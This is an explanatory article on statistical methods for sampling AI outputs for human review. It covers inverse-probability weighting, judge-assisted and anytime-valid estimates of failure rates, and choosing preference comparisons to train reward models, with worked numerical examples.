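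They also used a dataset in which humans labeled whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a source. Combining the two raters helped there too, but separate rates did little better than a single well-chosen rate. Separate rates often did much better when they were based on the cheap rater's true errors, which nobody would know in practice, so the problem was the estimate of uncertainty. A single rate doesn't depend on that estimate, and it did better than the expensive rater alone in all their experiments.

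### Dividing labels between tasks

A company with many products or types of task has to decide how many labels each should get. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, define a task's difficulty as the variance in human answers that remains after making the best use of an AI system's predictions. If the difficulties were known, each task should get labels in proportion to

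√(importance × difficulty / cost per label).

The best split can change considerably when some outputs take longer to review than others. If each doubtful run in the example took an hour to review instead of 15 minutes, the best use of 100 hours would be to review about 189 fine runs and 53 doubtful ones.

Their method estimates how difficult each task is as it collects labels. It starts with three labels per task, then repeatedly adds one to the task where it estimates another label would reduce the error most per dollar. Like the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, it adds to each estimate a margin that shrinks as labels come in. Without this margin, a task whose first few labels happened to agree would look easy and might get too few labels to correct the mistake.

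The method saved up to 22.7% of labels in a simulation and at most 4.5% in a real survey, compared with giving every task the same number of labels. The survey had 68 multiple-choice questions and over 2,000 respondents, and GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers.

The main reason for the gap is that the survey questions were more alike in difficulty. In the simulation, the scale of the variance could differ between questions by a factor of about 55. In the survey, the hardest question was only ten times as difficult as the easiest, and it should get about three times as many labels because the rule allocates them in proportion to the square root of difficulty. With an equal split, the expected squared error was 36.4% above the optimum in the simulation but about 10% above it in the survey. Even if all the difficulties were known in advance, a method could save at most about 27% of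 the labels in the simulation and 9% in the survey.

The method also achieved only about half of the possible saving in the survey, because it had to estimate each question's difficulty from few labels. These estimates were least reliable for the 25 questions with only two possible answers. If 10% of people answer yes to a question, there is a 73% chance that the first three respondents all say no. The estimated variance is then zero, so the method tends to assign the question few further labels while the estimate of its answer is still inaccurate. With fewer than about 1,650 labels in total, or 24 per question, an equal split was more accurate than the adaptive method.

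GPT-4.1-mini predicted the same answer for everyone on 21 of the 68 questions, and its predictions on the others didn't make some questions much easier to estimate than the rest. Allocating labels according to the variance of the human answers alone would have been almost as good, with an expected error only 0.24% higher than with the optimal allocation.

Ye and colleagues tested this explanation by rescaling the survey data. When they exaggerated the differences in difficulty between questions, the method's squared error with 2,000 labels was 18.4% lower than an equal split's. When they shrank those differences, the equal split was the most accurate of the methods that could be used in practice. The largest improvement, a 40% lower error, came from made-up scenarios in which importance, cost and difficulty all varied together. A company whose tasks are similar in all three respects would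 lose little accuracy by giving each task the same number of labels.

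## Correcting for outputs that were not picked at random

If the company reviews 257 fine runs and 143 doubtful ones, it will find about 74 failures, only two or three of them among the fine runs. That is 18.5% of the 400 reviews, while the true failure rate is 5.9%. The plain average is too high because doubtful runs make up a tenth of all runs but more than a third of the reviewed ones. This is called selection bias, and reviewing more runs at the same unequal rates would not reduce it.

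The remedy is to count each reviewed run by one divided by its review probability. A fine run has a 2.9% chance of review (257 in 9,000), so each reviewed one stands for 35 runs. A doubtful run has a 14.3% chance, so each stands for about 7. In an average sample, the weighted failures come to

2.57 × 35 + 71.5 × 7 ≈ 590,

which is 5.9% of 10,000. This is inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. With two groups, it gives the same answer as weighting each group's failure rate by its share of all runs. It also works when every run has its own review probability.

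The correction relies on random selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows what labels can establish without it. If the company had picked its 400 runs by hand and found 74 failures, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.74%, if every unreviewed run passed, to 96.74%, if every unreviewed run failed. The company therefore has to record each run's review probability when it draws the sample. If an employee then adds some suspicious-looking runs, or reviewers skip the long ones, the recorded probabilities are wrong and the weights no longer remove the bias.

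### Adding the judge's scores

Weighting alone ignores the 9,600 runs that nobody reviewed, although the judge has scored them all. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès use those scores as well. Their estimate is the average, over all runs, of

f + (R / p) × (Y − f).

Here f is the label the judge predicts, Y is the human label, p is the review probability, and R is 1 if a person reviews the run and 0 otherwise. An unreviewed run contributes the judge's prediction. A reviewed run contributes the prediction plus a correction, which is the human label minus the prediction, multiplied by the weight. For example, a run with a predicted failure probability of 1% and a weight of 35 contributes 34.66 if the reviewer finds that it failed and −0.34 if it passed. These numbers make no sense as individual labels, but the average contribution over all runs is a sensible estimate of the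 failure rate.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. R equals 1 with probability p, so R/p averages 1. The draw doesn't depend on the label, so a run contributes f + (Y − f) = Y on average, and the judge's prediction, f, cancels out.

Suppose a software error swaps the judge's scores, so that the fine runs get a failure probability of 50% and the doubtful ones get 1%. The average score is then 45.1%. The human labels reveal that the scores are 49 percentage points too high for fine runs and 49 points too low for doubtful ones. Correcting for both gives

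0.451 − 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.059.

A bad judge does make the estimate less precise, though. Zrnic and Candès show that the variance is

(1/n) × [variance of Y + average of (Y − f)² × (1/p − 1)],

where n is the number of all outputs, reviewed or not. If the judge were always right, the second term would vanish, and the estimate would be as precise as if people had reviewed all 10,000 runs. The table applies the formula to the running example, with 400 reviews on average. Some figures are slightly higher than in the previous section because the number of reviews now varies by chance and the 10,000 runs themselves count as a sample of the agent's work.

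| Judge's prediction for fine and doubtful runs | Standard error, equal review probabilities (points) | Standard error, Neyman probabilities (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (f = 0 for every run) | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 1% and 50% | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 50% and 1% (swapped) | 2.58 | 2.83 |
| Always right | 0.24 | 0.24 |

When every output is equally likely to be reviewed, the estimator is the same as in prediction-powered inference. Active statistical inference generalizes this by letting review probabilities depend on the judge's uncertainty. Zrnic and Candès report that it can save more than 80% of the labels that a random sample would need. But the random-sample estimate in that comparison did not use predictions, so the figure combines the benefit of having a predictor with the benefit of choosing what to label.

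As before, the judge doesn't help if the company rounds its marks to 0 or 1. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested the effect of such rounding when three language models classified news sentences, online comments and reports of protests to estimate quantities such as how much hate speech differs between platforms. Estimates corrected with human labels had 3.4% to 20.8% less error when they used the models' full probabilities instead of only their top category, with an improvement in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

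Even so, on the online comments, two of the three models gave a larger error than human labels alone. Wang and Li fixed this by using some of the human labels to fit a small model that converts the language model's probabilities into an expected human label. The error was then lower than with human labels alone in all nine combinations.

### The cost of small review probabilities

With a weight of 35, a single failure among the reviewed fine runs moves the estimate by 35/10,000, or 0.35 percentage points. The jump grows as the review probability shrinks. If the company trusted its judge too much and reviewed only 61 fine runs, each would stand for about 148, and one failure would move the estimate by about 1.5 points.

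Most of the time the company would not see such a jump, because there is a 54% chance that 61 fine runs contain no failure. The estimate is then about 5%, which is too low. Because the fine runs all have the same label, the usual formula also gives that group zero uncertainty and produces a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 5.5%, which excludes the true value. In the remaining samples, the estimate tends to be too high. The estimate is right on average over many samples, but the company draws only one sample. With 257 fine runs, the chance of finding no failure among them falls to 8%.

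If some runs have no chance of being reviewed, weighting cannot correct for their absence, and the estimate depends on the judge being right about them. Methods therefore set a minimum review probability. A minimum of 1% caps the weights at 100, so no single label can move the company's estimate by more than about one point. However, it also means that at least 90 of the 400 reviews, on average, go to fine runs.

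Mixing in a constant probability has the same effect. Zrnic and Candès tune the mixture on earlier labelled data if they have any. When they go through the outputs one by one, they make the constant half of the mixture by default. In the running example, every run would then have at least a 2% chance of review, so no run's weight could exceed 50.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* mixes uniform sampling with selection by uncertainty, choosing the mixture that gives the lowest variance even if the estimates of the model's errors are off by some limited amount. In a test on a survey about Joe Biden's political messaging, selection by uncertainty had a much higher variance than uniform sampling when there were few labels from which to learn where the model went wrong. The robust mixture was never worse than either, and it moved away from uniform sampling as the error estimates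 improved. The result depends on how much misestimation the user allows for, and the paper leaves open how best to set this. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by considering only smooth rules for setting the sampling probabilities and learning which rule gives the lowest variance.

### When a constant probability does just as well

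The safest mixture is a constant probability for every output, and in some data using it doesn't make the estimate less precise. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran Zrnic and Candès's published code on the same survey with different mixtures. Ignoring the model's uncertainty altogether gave slightly narrower intervals than the default half-and-half mixture. Similarly, with politeness ratings, wine reviews and synthetic data, the constant probability did about as well and often slightly better.

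Sfyraki and Wang also offer a theoretical argument, but it covers only rules that set an output's review probability without looking at that output. These rules may learn from everything that came before it. Sfyraki and Wang show that a standard learning algorithm ends up at the highest constant probability that the budget allows. This is expected because such a rule can only change how many outputs people review, and more reviews always lower the variance. The argument does not explain why looking at the current output failed to help in the experiments. In the running example, looking at it cuts the standard error from 0.93 to 0.71 points, because the judge's marks separate two very different groups. The survey answers and wine ratings may have differed less in how predictable they were, or the models may have been poor at identifying the hard ones.

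In the same experiments, both the mixture and the near-constant rule beat a baseline that also reviewed at a constant rate but never updated its predictor. This suggests that retraining the predictor as labels came in helped more than choosing which outputs to label.

Retraining does not bias the estimate as long as the prediction and the review probability for each output are fixed before its label arrives. R/p then still averages 1 for each output, whatever the earlier labels were. The company could change its review rates every week and still combine all the labels, giving each label the weight in effect when its output was drawn.

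### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the truth in about 95 samples out of 100 if the number of reviews doesn't depend on what the reviewers find. Labels usually arrive one at a time, and stopping as soon as the result looks precise enough violates that condition, so the interval can't be relied on to contain the truth that often.

Suppose the company reviews runs at random and stops when its interval extends no more than two percentage points on either side of the estimate. At the true failure rate of 5.9%, this takes about 530 reviews. But the company doesn't know the true rate and calculates the width from the failures it has found so far, so it stops earlier when its estimate is too low and later when its estimate is too high. If by chance only 3% of the reviewed runs have failed, it stops after 280 reviews with an interval from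 1% to 5%, which excludes the true rate. If 9% have failed, it needs nearly 800 reviews, and the additional ones will usually bring the estimate back towards 5.9%.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns that repeating an ordinary test as labels arrive, and stopping at the first significant result, produces too many false alarms. If two models are equally good and the company tests for a difference ten times at regular intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, even though the chance for each test is only 5%. Choosing the outputs adaptively doesn't fix this. *CELEUS* (2026), which develops a method for evaluating language models, points out that the confidence intervals from existing adaptive selection methods are generally not valid if a user keeps checking them and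 stops when they look good.

An anytime-valid method fixes this with a stronger guarantee. It produces a new interval after every label, and there is a 95% probability that all of these intervals contain the true value. The company can then stop at any time, for any reason, because the interval it stops at is one of them.

One way to construct such intervals is to imagine a gambler for every possible failure rate. Each starts with $1 and bets against one rate, at odds that would be fair if that rate were correct. Take the gambler who bets against a failure rate of 20%. Every time a randomly chosen run passes, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1.2, and every time one fails, it shrinks to a fifth. If 20% of runs really do fail, the gambler gains nothing on average, since

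0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.

A gambler who plays a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how long the game lasts. So when a gambler reaches $20, the company can rule out the rate that gambler bet against. Ruling out a rate of 20% takes 17 passes in a row, or 26 passes if there is also one failure. The interval consists of the rates that have not been ruled out. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being ruled out, so the company can check the interval after every label.

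When review probabilities differ, the gamblers bet on the corrected values f + (R/p) × (Y − f) instead of the labels. These values can be very large when p is small. Because gamblers can't lose more than they have, they must place tiny bets if a value could be as large as 35, and they then need many more labels to rule anything out. This is another reason to set a minimum review probability.

### AAELI step by step

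*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines weighting, judge scores, learned review probabilities and anytime-valid intervals in one method, AAELI. The user chooses an average review rate, such as 20%, and the interval width at which to stop. Outputs then arrive one by one.

1. Several LLM judges score the new output.
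2. At the start, every output has the same chance of going to a human. This phase lasts until at least 30 human labels have come in.
3. After that, AAELI uses the labels so far to predict two things from the judges' scores and any other known features: the average human label for such an output, and the standard deviation of that label. When fitting these predictions, it weights each labelled output by one divided by its review probability.
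4. It sets the review probability in proportion to the predicted standard deviation, subject to a minimum, and scales the probabilities so that their average matches the chosen review rate.
5. A random draw decides whether a person labels the output.
6. AAELI updates its estimate and the gamblers' winnings, and discards every value whose gambler has reached $20.
7. If the remaining interval is narrow enough, the process stops. Otherwise, the next output arrives.

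The estimate in the sixth step differs slightly from the one that Zrnic and Candès use. After weighting, the reviewed outputs should have about the same average prediction as all outputs. If their average is higher, the average human label in the sample is probably too high as well, so AAELI lowers the estimate. It uses the earlier data to set the size of this adjustment. The adjustment also corrects for judges' scores that are all too high by the same amount or spread over too narrow a range.

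None of this requires accurate judges. In separate simulations, Gao and colleagues shifted all the judges' scores upwards, raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82, and had all the judges fail together on about 8% of the outputs. The intervals still contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level. Poor judges only increase the number of human labels needed.

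### How many labels AAELI saved

The main test used 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with human preferences, which was about 62% of the time. Three cheaper models served as judges. AAELI needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the next-best method, an anytime-valid version of robust sampling. For an interval eight points wide, the difference grew to 260 labels. On two other datasets, the difference at a width of ten points was smaller. AAELI needed 483 labels instead of 566 to estimate the average political leaning of news articles, and 616 instead of 742 to estimate the share of headlines that contain misinformation.

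Choosing the right outputs accounts for less of this gain than one might expect. In a simulation where a fifth of the outputs were much harder to predict than the rest, AAELI's learned probabilities saved 10.4% of labels compared with a constant probability. Setting the probabilities by the judges' uncertainty was no better than a constant, and setting them by how much the judges disagreed was markedly worse. AAELI's way of using the labels saved more. When every method reviewed at the same constant rate, AAELI needed 36.4% fewer labels than an anytime-valid version of prediction-powered inference. Part of that difference came from how the methods place their bets. In a comparison with more closely matched bets and well-calibrated predictions, AAELI and the other methods performed about equally well, except at the narrowest widths.

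AAELI lets reviewers stop at any time, but this makes its interval wider. In the simulation with a 20% review rate, the interval was 5.4 percentage points wide on average after 10,000 outputs. An ordinary interval, calculated once at the end with the same estimator, was 3.4 points wide. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, AAELI would need roughly two and a half times as many labels to match the ordinary interval.

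A company that wants an ordinary 95% interval ten points wide can decide in advance to review 385 random outputs, fewer than half of the 870 labels AAELI used on Chatbot Arena. That sample is large enough whatever the true rate is, and it requires no judge. The ordinary interval is only approximate, while AAELI's guarantee is exact, but with several hundred labels the approximation is good unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%.

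Anytime-valid methods are therefore most useful when the answer might become clear early. If a company only needs to know whether its agent fails less than 20% of the time, a few dozen reviews could be enough if the agent is good, but a fixed plan would continue regardless. These methods are also useful for a dashboard that people check every day, because nobody knows in advance when someone will act on the numbers. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develops anytime-valid intervals for a single model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

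Gao and colleagues assume that the judges cost nothing, that the human labels contain no mistakes and that the kind of output stays the same over time. The last assumption fails whenever a company updates its agent. Labels from before the update then describe a system no longer in use, so the company has to start a new interval.

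## Choosing comparisons to train a reward model

A company that wants to train its agent on human judgements needs a reward model, not just a failure rate. A label's value then depends on how much it improves the reward model's predictions for unreviewed outputs.

Suppose reviewers have already compared fifty pairs of customer emails that differed only in politeness. The reward model can predict the next comparison of this kind well, so another label would add little information. Labeling a pair that differed in accuracy would add more, even if the pair were no harder to judge.

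Unequal selection also harms a reward model less than it harms an estimate of the failure rate. The reward model predicts the label for a given pair, so it doesn't matter how many pairs of each kind the company picks, as long as the choice depends only on the outputs and on earlier labels. This holds only if the model has the right form. If people prefer longer answers up to a point and shorter ones beyond it, a model that is linear in length will learn to favour longer answers when trained on short ones, and shorter answers when trained on long ones. The company should therefore test the finished reward model on randomly drawn pairs.

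### The Bradley-Terry model

Reviewers usually compare two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability that a reviewer prefers answer A to answer B as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

If the rewards are equal, p is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, 2 makes it 88%, and 3 makes it 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change p, so comparisons can only reveal differences between rewards. The model works the same way if reviewers compare single steps instead of whole answers.

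To predict rewards for new answers, the company needs to relate reward to measurable features of an answer. A common way to get these features is to remove a language model's last layer and use the numbers it then produces for the answer. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the company estimates the weights from the labels. Real models have thousands of features, but a simple example might have only two, accuracy with a weight of 2 and politeness with a weight of 1. If answer A is one unit more accurate than B and one unit less polite, the difference in features is z = (1, −1). The difference in reward is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, so 73% of reviewers should prefer A.

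### How much a comparison reveals

The information matrix summarises how precisely a set of comparisons pins down the weights. It is the sum, over all compared pairs, of

p(1 − p) × zzᵀ,

where zzᵀ is the table of products of every two entries of z. The inverse of this matrix is approximately the variance of the estimated weights.

With a single feature, the matrix is a single number. If reviewers compare 100 pairs that differ by one unit and split evenly, the information is 100 × 0.25 = 25, and the standard error of the weight is 1/√25 = 0.2. If they prefer the same answer 95% of the time, the information falls to 4.75 and the standard error rises to 0.46. Near-unanimous labels therefore show which answer is better, but give a less precise estimate of how much better it is.

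A larger difference in features makes a comparison more informative, because the formula includes the square of z. But it also pushes p towards 0 or 1, which makes the comparison less informative. For a single feature, the most informative comparison has a reward difference of about 2.4, where 92% of reviewers prefer the same answer.

### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

With several features, the company has to weigh precision about one against precision about another. A D-optimal design picks the pairs that maximise the determinant of the information matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc. The area covered by the plausible combinations of weights is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so a larger determinant means less uncertainty overall.

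The table shows three ways to use two labels. To keep the numbers simple, it leaves out the p(1 − p) weights, which would multiply every determinant by 1/16 if reviewers were evenly split on each pair.

| Differences in accuracy and politeness | Determinant | Variance of accuracy weight | Variance of politeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) | 0.01 | 1 | 200 |
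| (1, 0) twice | 0 | 0.5 | unlimited |

In the second row, the two pairs are almost the same comparison, so the labels give very little information about politeness and the plausible area is ten times as large as in the first row. In the third row, the labels give no information about politeness.

A G-optimal design instead minimises the largest prediction variance. For a pair with feature difference z, the variance of the predicted reward difference is zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the information matrix. Suppose the company gives 90% of its labels to accuracy pairs, (1, 0), and 10% to politeness pairs, (0, 1). Ignoring the weights again, the variances of the two predictions are 1.1 and 10, each divided by the number of labels. An even split makes both numbers 2, which is the lowest the larger one can be.

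The even split also maximises the determinant, at 0.25 instead of 0.09. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the shares of labels that maximise the determinant are also the ones that minimise the worst prediction variance. At the optimum, this variance equals the number of features divided by the number of labels.

The equivalence changes once the p(1 − p) weights are included. If reviewers are evenly split on the accuracy pair but agree 90% of the time on the politeness pair, the D-optimal design still divides the labels equally. To make the two predictions equally precise, though, the company would have to give 74% of the labels to the politeness pair, because each of those labels is less informative.

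### Choosing every pair before the first label

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) propose a fixed design called ODPO. They argue that waiting for each label before choosing the next pair is impractical when people do the labelling. Their method starts with a large pool of prompts, each with several answers, and calculates the feature difference for every pair of answers to the same prompt. An algorithm then sets each pair's share of the labels by repeatedly finding the pair whose predicted reward difference is most uncertain and increasing its share, until the largest variance among the pairs is close to the Kiefer-Wolfowitz minimum. Reviewers label the chosen pairs, some of them more than once, and the company fits the reward model once at the end.

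The most useful comparison may include a bad answer. In an example from Scheid and colleagues, comparing two excellent answers reveals little because their features are nearly the same. Comparing one of them with a worse but different answer is more useful. Having reviewers spend time on bad answers does no harm, since the labels are used only to train the reward model.

They also show why it helps to have the whole pool at the start. Suppose prompts arrive one at a time, and the answers to each prompt differ only in accuracy until the last prompt, whose answers differ only in politeness. No selection rule could have gathered enough information from the earlier prompts to judge those last answers.

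ODPO ignores the p(1 − p) weights and treats preferences as a linear function of the features, because p depends on the rewards, which are unknown before the first label. This does little harm under the paper's assumption that reward differences never exceed 2, since p(1 − p) then stays between 0.105 and 0.25. If a difference reaches 5, p(1 − p) falls to 0.0066, and the linear rule overestimates the information in that comparison by a factor of almost 40.

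The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Its main result bounds the shortfall in reward when the trained model picks an answer for each prompt, measured on the prompt where it does worst. With d features and T labels, the shortfall is at most proportional to d/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, and no other method can improve on that rate in the worst case. The bound is useful for comparing methods in theory, but it is too loose for a company to use in setting a budget. Under the paper's assumptions the shortfall can never exceed 2, and with 3,072 features the bound only drops below 2 after about 40 billion comparisons.

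### Updating the design and choosing the reviewer

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) object in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a design without the p(1 − p) weights is not guaranteed to be optimal. Their method is adaptive, so it can estimate the weights from earlier labels.

1. Reviewers label a first set of pairs, and the method fits the reward model to them.
2. For every remaining pair, the method calculates how much another label would increase the determinant.
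3. A reviewer labels the pair with the largest increase.
4. The method refits the reward model and returns to the second step.

The calculation in the second step is simple, because adding a pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) × zᵀM⁻¹z.

The last factor is the current variance of the prediction for that pair, so the rule favours pairs for which both the label and the reward model's prediction are uncertain. Suppose reviewers have labelled nine accuracy pairs and one politeness pair. Without the weights, labelling another accuracy pair would multiply the determinant by 1.11, and labelling another politeness pair would double it.

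The method also chooses who labels each pair. Liu and colleagues give each reviewer a "rationality" score β for each topic, and multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by β. A reviewer with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the better answer. The information from a label is then proportional to β²p(1 − p).

They prove that the reviewer with the highest β is not always the most informative. If two answers differ in reward by 1, a reviewer with β = 5 prefers the better one 99% of the time, so the label gives little information about the size of the difference. The information factor is 0.17 for this reviewer, compared with 0.20 for a reviewer with β = 1. If the answers differ by only 0.2, the factor is 4.9 for the reviewer with β = 5 and 0.25 for the one with β = 1. The company should therefore send close pairs to its most reliable reviewers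 and can leave clear ones to others.

In a simulation with five features, 20 artificial reviewers and 1,000 labels, the average error in the estimated weights was 1.25, compared with 3.30 for random selection. Choosing only the pairs gave an error of 1.48 with the p(1 − p) weights and 1.84 with the linear approximation. The estimates were still poor, because setting all five weights to zero would have given a lower error, about 1.12.

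The main test with human labels used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored two to four answers to each question. Liu and colleagues turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the people into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and let each method use 5,000 labels. The reward model was a weighted sum of 3,072 features from the language model Gemma-7b-it. The reward model picked an answer to each question, and the researchers looked up the score people had given that answer. The table shows the averages of these scores when the method chose labels in batches of 50 or 100.

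| What the method chose | Average score, batches of 50 | Average score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random pairs and reviewers) | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Pairs, with the linear approximation | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Pairs, with p(1 − p) weights | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Reviewer groups | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs and reviewer groups | 69.7 | 69.8 |

Choosing both gave the highest scores, but they were only 1.0 and 0.5 points above random selection. Choosing only the pairs, with the correct weights, did worse than random selection in both cases. It also did slightly worse than the linear approximation, so the theoretical problem with that approximation did not visibly lower scores here. APO, an earlier method that picks the pair with the most uncertain prediction, scored about 66.

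The differences were larger on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better answer first. On three sets of general instructions, with batches of 50, the full method was right 81% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 85% for random selection. On programming tasks, it was right only 56% to 63% of the time, not much better than guessing.

Liu and colleagues estimated each reviewer's β from preference data before selection began, then treated the estimates as known. A company without existing data would also have to pay for labels to estimate β.

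Batches can also be redundant. The method ranks all pairs before it adds any, so the top 50 may include many near-copies of the same comparison. In the simulation, though, batches of 50 cut the computing time from about 1,000 seconds to 28 and raised the error only from 1.25 to 1.29.

### Whether near-ties are the most informative

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise D- and G-optimal designs because they depend only on how uncertain predictions are. If the reward model only has to rank the two answers in each pair correctly, a very uncertain prediction may already be good enough. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 3 for one pair, give or take 2, and 0.2 for another, give or take 0.8. A G-optimal design would prioritise narrowing the first interval because it is wider. But that whole interval lies above zero, so the ranking is already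 clear, while the second runs from −0.6 to 1, so either answer could be better.

Their simpler algorithm picks the pair with the highest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated reward difference|.

The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the second goes to a reviewer.

Zhao and Jun prove that their selection rule can save many labels in a special case. Each of d pairs differs in a different feature, and all the reward differences are 1 except for one small difference, ε. A rule that selects pairs only by uncertainty requests labels for all d pairs about equally often, so it needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε². Their rule stops requesting labels for the easy pairs early, so it needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, though the proofs leave out constants and logarithmic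 factors.

The result depends on treating every wrong ranking as equally serious. If two answers differ in reward by only 0.1, choosing the worse one loses only 0.1. That mistake is minor by Scheid and colleagues' measure, which counts lost reward, and a company might not want to spend most of its budget avoiding it. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model must rank all the answers in detail, not just pick the best one. They also have to assume that no pair is exactly tied. If one were, its interval would never exclude zero, and once the other rankings were settled, the rule would spend every remaining label on that pair.

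Close pairs can be worth labeling even though reviewers are least consistent on them. If 55% of people prefer answer A, it takes about 400 independent labels to be confident that the majority does, whereas a handful is enough if 90% prefer it. But a reward model can learn from a close pair without establishing which answer is slightly better. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label gives information about the difference in rewards in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a reviewer prefers A, so it gives the most when reviewers are evenly split. An even split shows that the two rewards are about equal, which helps the model predict other pairs.

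How much a comparison reveals about people's preferences depends on why the pair is close. Comparing two nearly identical emails reveals almost nothing. An accurate but rude email and a polite one with a mistake may be just as close, but comparing them reveals how much accuracy people will give up for politeness. If both features have a weight of 1, pairs whose features differ by (0.1, −0.1) and (3, −3) are both exact ties, but the second provides 900 times as much information. Zhao and Jun's rule accounts for this because near-copies have narrow intervals, while a rule that picks the smallest estimated difference does not.

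The objection is stronger if reviewers guess when a choice is difficult. If half the labels on close pairs are guesses, the information from each label falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. A pair with the same feature differences on which 90% of reviewers agree provides 0.09 if nobody guesses, so the close pair is better only if fewer than 40% of its labels are guesses. Guessing does more harm if reviewers who can't decide tend to pick the longer answer, because the reward model will learn to favour length.

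A company can check whether reviewers are guessing by training a reward model on clear pairs and comparing its predictions with new labels on fairly close pairs. If the model predicts that 73% of reviewers will prefer one answer and only 62% do, about half of the reviewers may be guessing.

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Anthropic HH, a public dataset of human preferences between AI answers. Each pair had one recorded label, so the test included any inconsistency among reviewers. The rule ranked new pairs more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection, APO and a D-optimal design. The D-optimal design did well at first but then improved more slowly. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated differences started slowly but nearly caught up later. These results support labelling close pairs only after a first round that covers the features broadly.

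They also used the reward models to choose the best of eight new answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with two other reward models, rather than people, scoring the results. Their rule beat all five alternatives, but its lead over the D-optimal design was smaller than its lead over some of the others, and some of the intervals for these leads included zero.

### Designing for the model that comes out of training

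A more accurate reward model doesn't always lead to a better language model, because some of the reward model's errors are on answers the language model would rarely give. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) therefore choose pairs by their effect on the final language model. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They aim for a model that earns high rewards while staying close to the original.

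They prove that the expected shortfall from the best possible model is roughly proportional to

(1/n) × trace(I × Σ⁻¹),

where n is the number of labels and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I measures how strongly a small change in each parameter affects the language model's outputs. Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the chosen pairs, where z now describes how each parameter affects the model's preference between the two answers. Like ODPO, the formula leaves out the p(1 − p) weights.

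Take the example of accuracy and politeness again, and suppose that I is 9 for accuracy and 1 for politeness. If each pair differs in one feature only, the trace is

9 / share of accuracy labels + 1 / share of politeness labels.

An even split, which is D-optimal, gives 18 + 2 = 20. The best split is three to one and gives 12 + 4 = 16, so the company could reach the same bound with 20% fewer labels. The best shares are proportional to the square roots of 9 and 1. This rule has the same form as Neyman allocation, with a feature's effect on the final model replacing a group's contribution to the variance.

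The ideal design depends on the final model, which doesn't exist yet. Han and colleagues use the original model instead, because training keeps the final one close to it. They can therefore choose all the pairs before anyone labels them. Answers are easy to generate, so they also suggest producing many for each prompt and having people compare only the most informative pairs. Eight answers, for example, form 28 pairs.

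They tested this by having GPT-2-large, a small and old language model, write film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward instead of people. In one experiment, the method chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two answers. In another, it chose one pair from eight answers to each of 175 prompts. For the same amount of change from the original model, models trained on the chosen pairs achieved higher rewards than models trained on arbitrary pairs.

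A larger test used 160,800 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic HH to train Pythia-2.8B. With 50% or 60% of the pairs, the model trained on selected pairs did better than one trained on arbitrary pairs at all three settings for the randomness of its answers. GPT-4.1 judged each model's answers against the answers people had preferred in the dataset. Every prompt came with a fixed pair of answers, so this test could not show whether generating more answers helps. Neither test with a language model included a D-optimal design or Zhao and Jun's rule, so the results don't show that designing for the final model is better than designing for the reward model.

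No selection rule helps if all the answers to a prompt are nearly the same. PILAF (Feng and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model generates answers during repeated rounds of training. Han and colleagues describe its aim as making the preference labels push the model in the same direction as the true reward would. PILAF requires new answers and labels in each round, while the comparisons in Han and colleagues' own design can go to reviewers in a single batch.

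### Scores or comparisons

The company could ask reviewers to score each answer instead of choosing the better of two. Reviewers have to read both answers either way, and reading takes most of the time. Scores show which answer is better and by how much. Liu and colleagues lost the size of the difference when they turned the PRISM scores into preferences, so a gap of two points and a gap of sixty became the same label.

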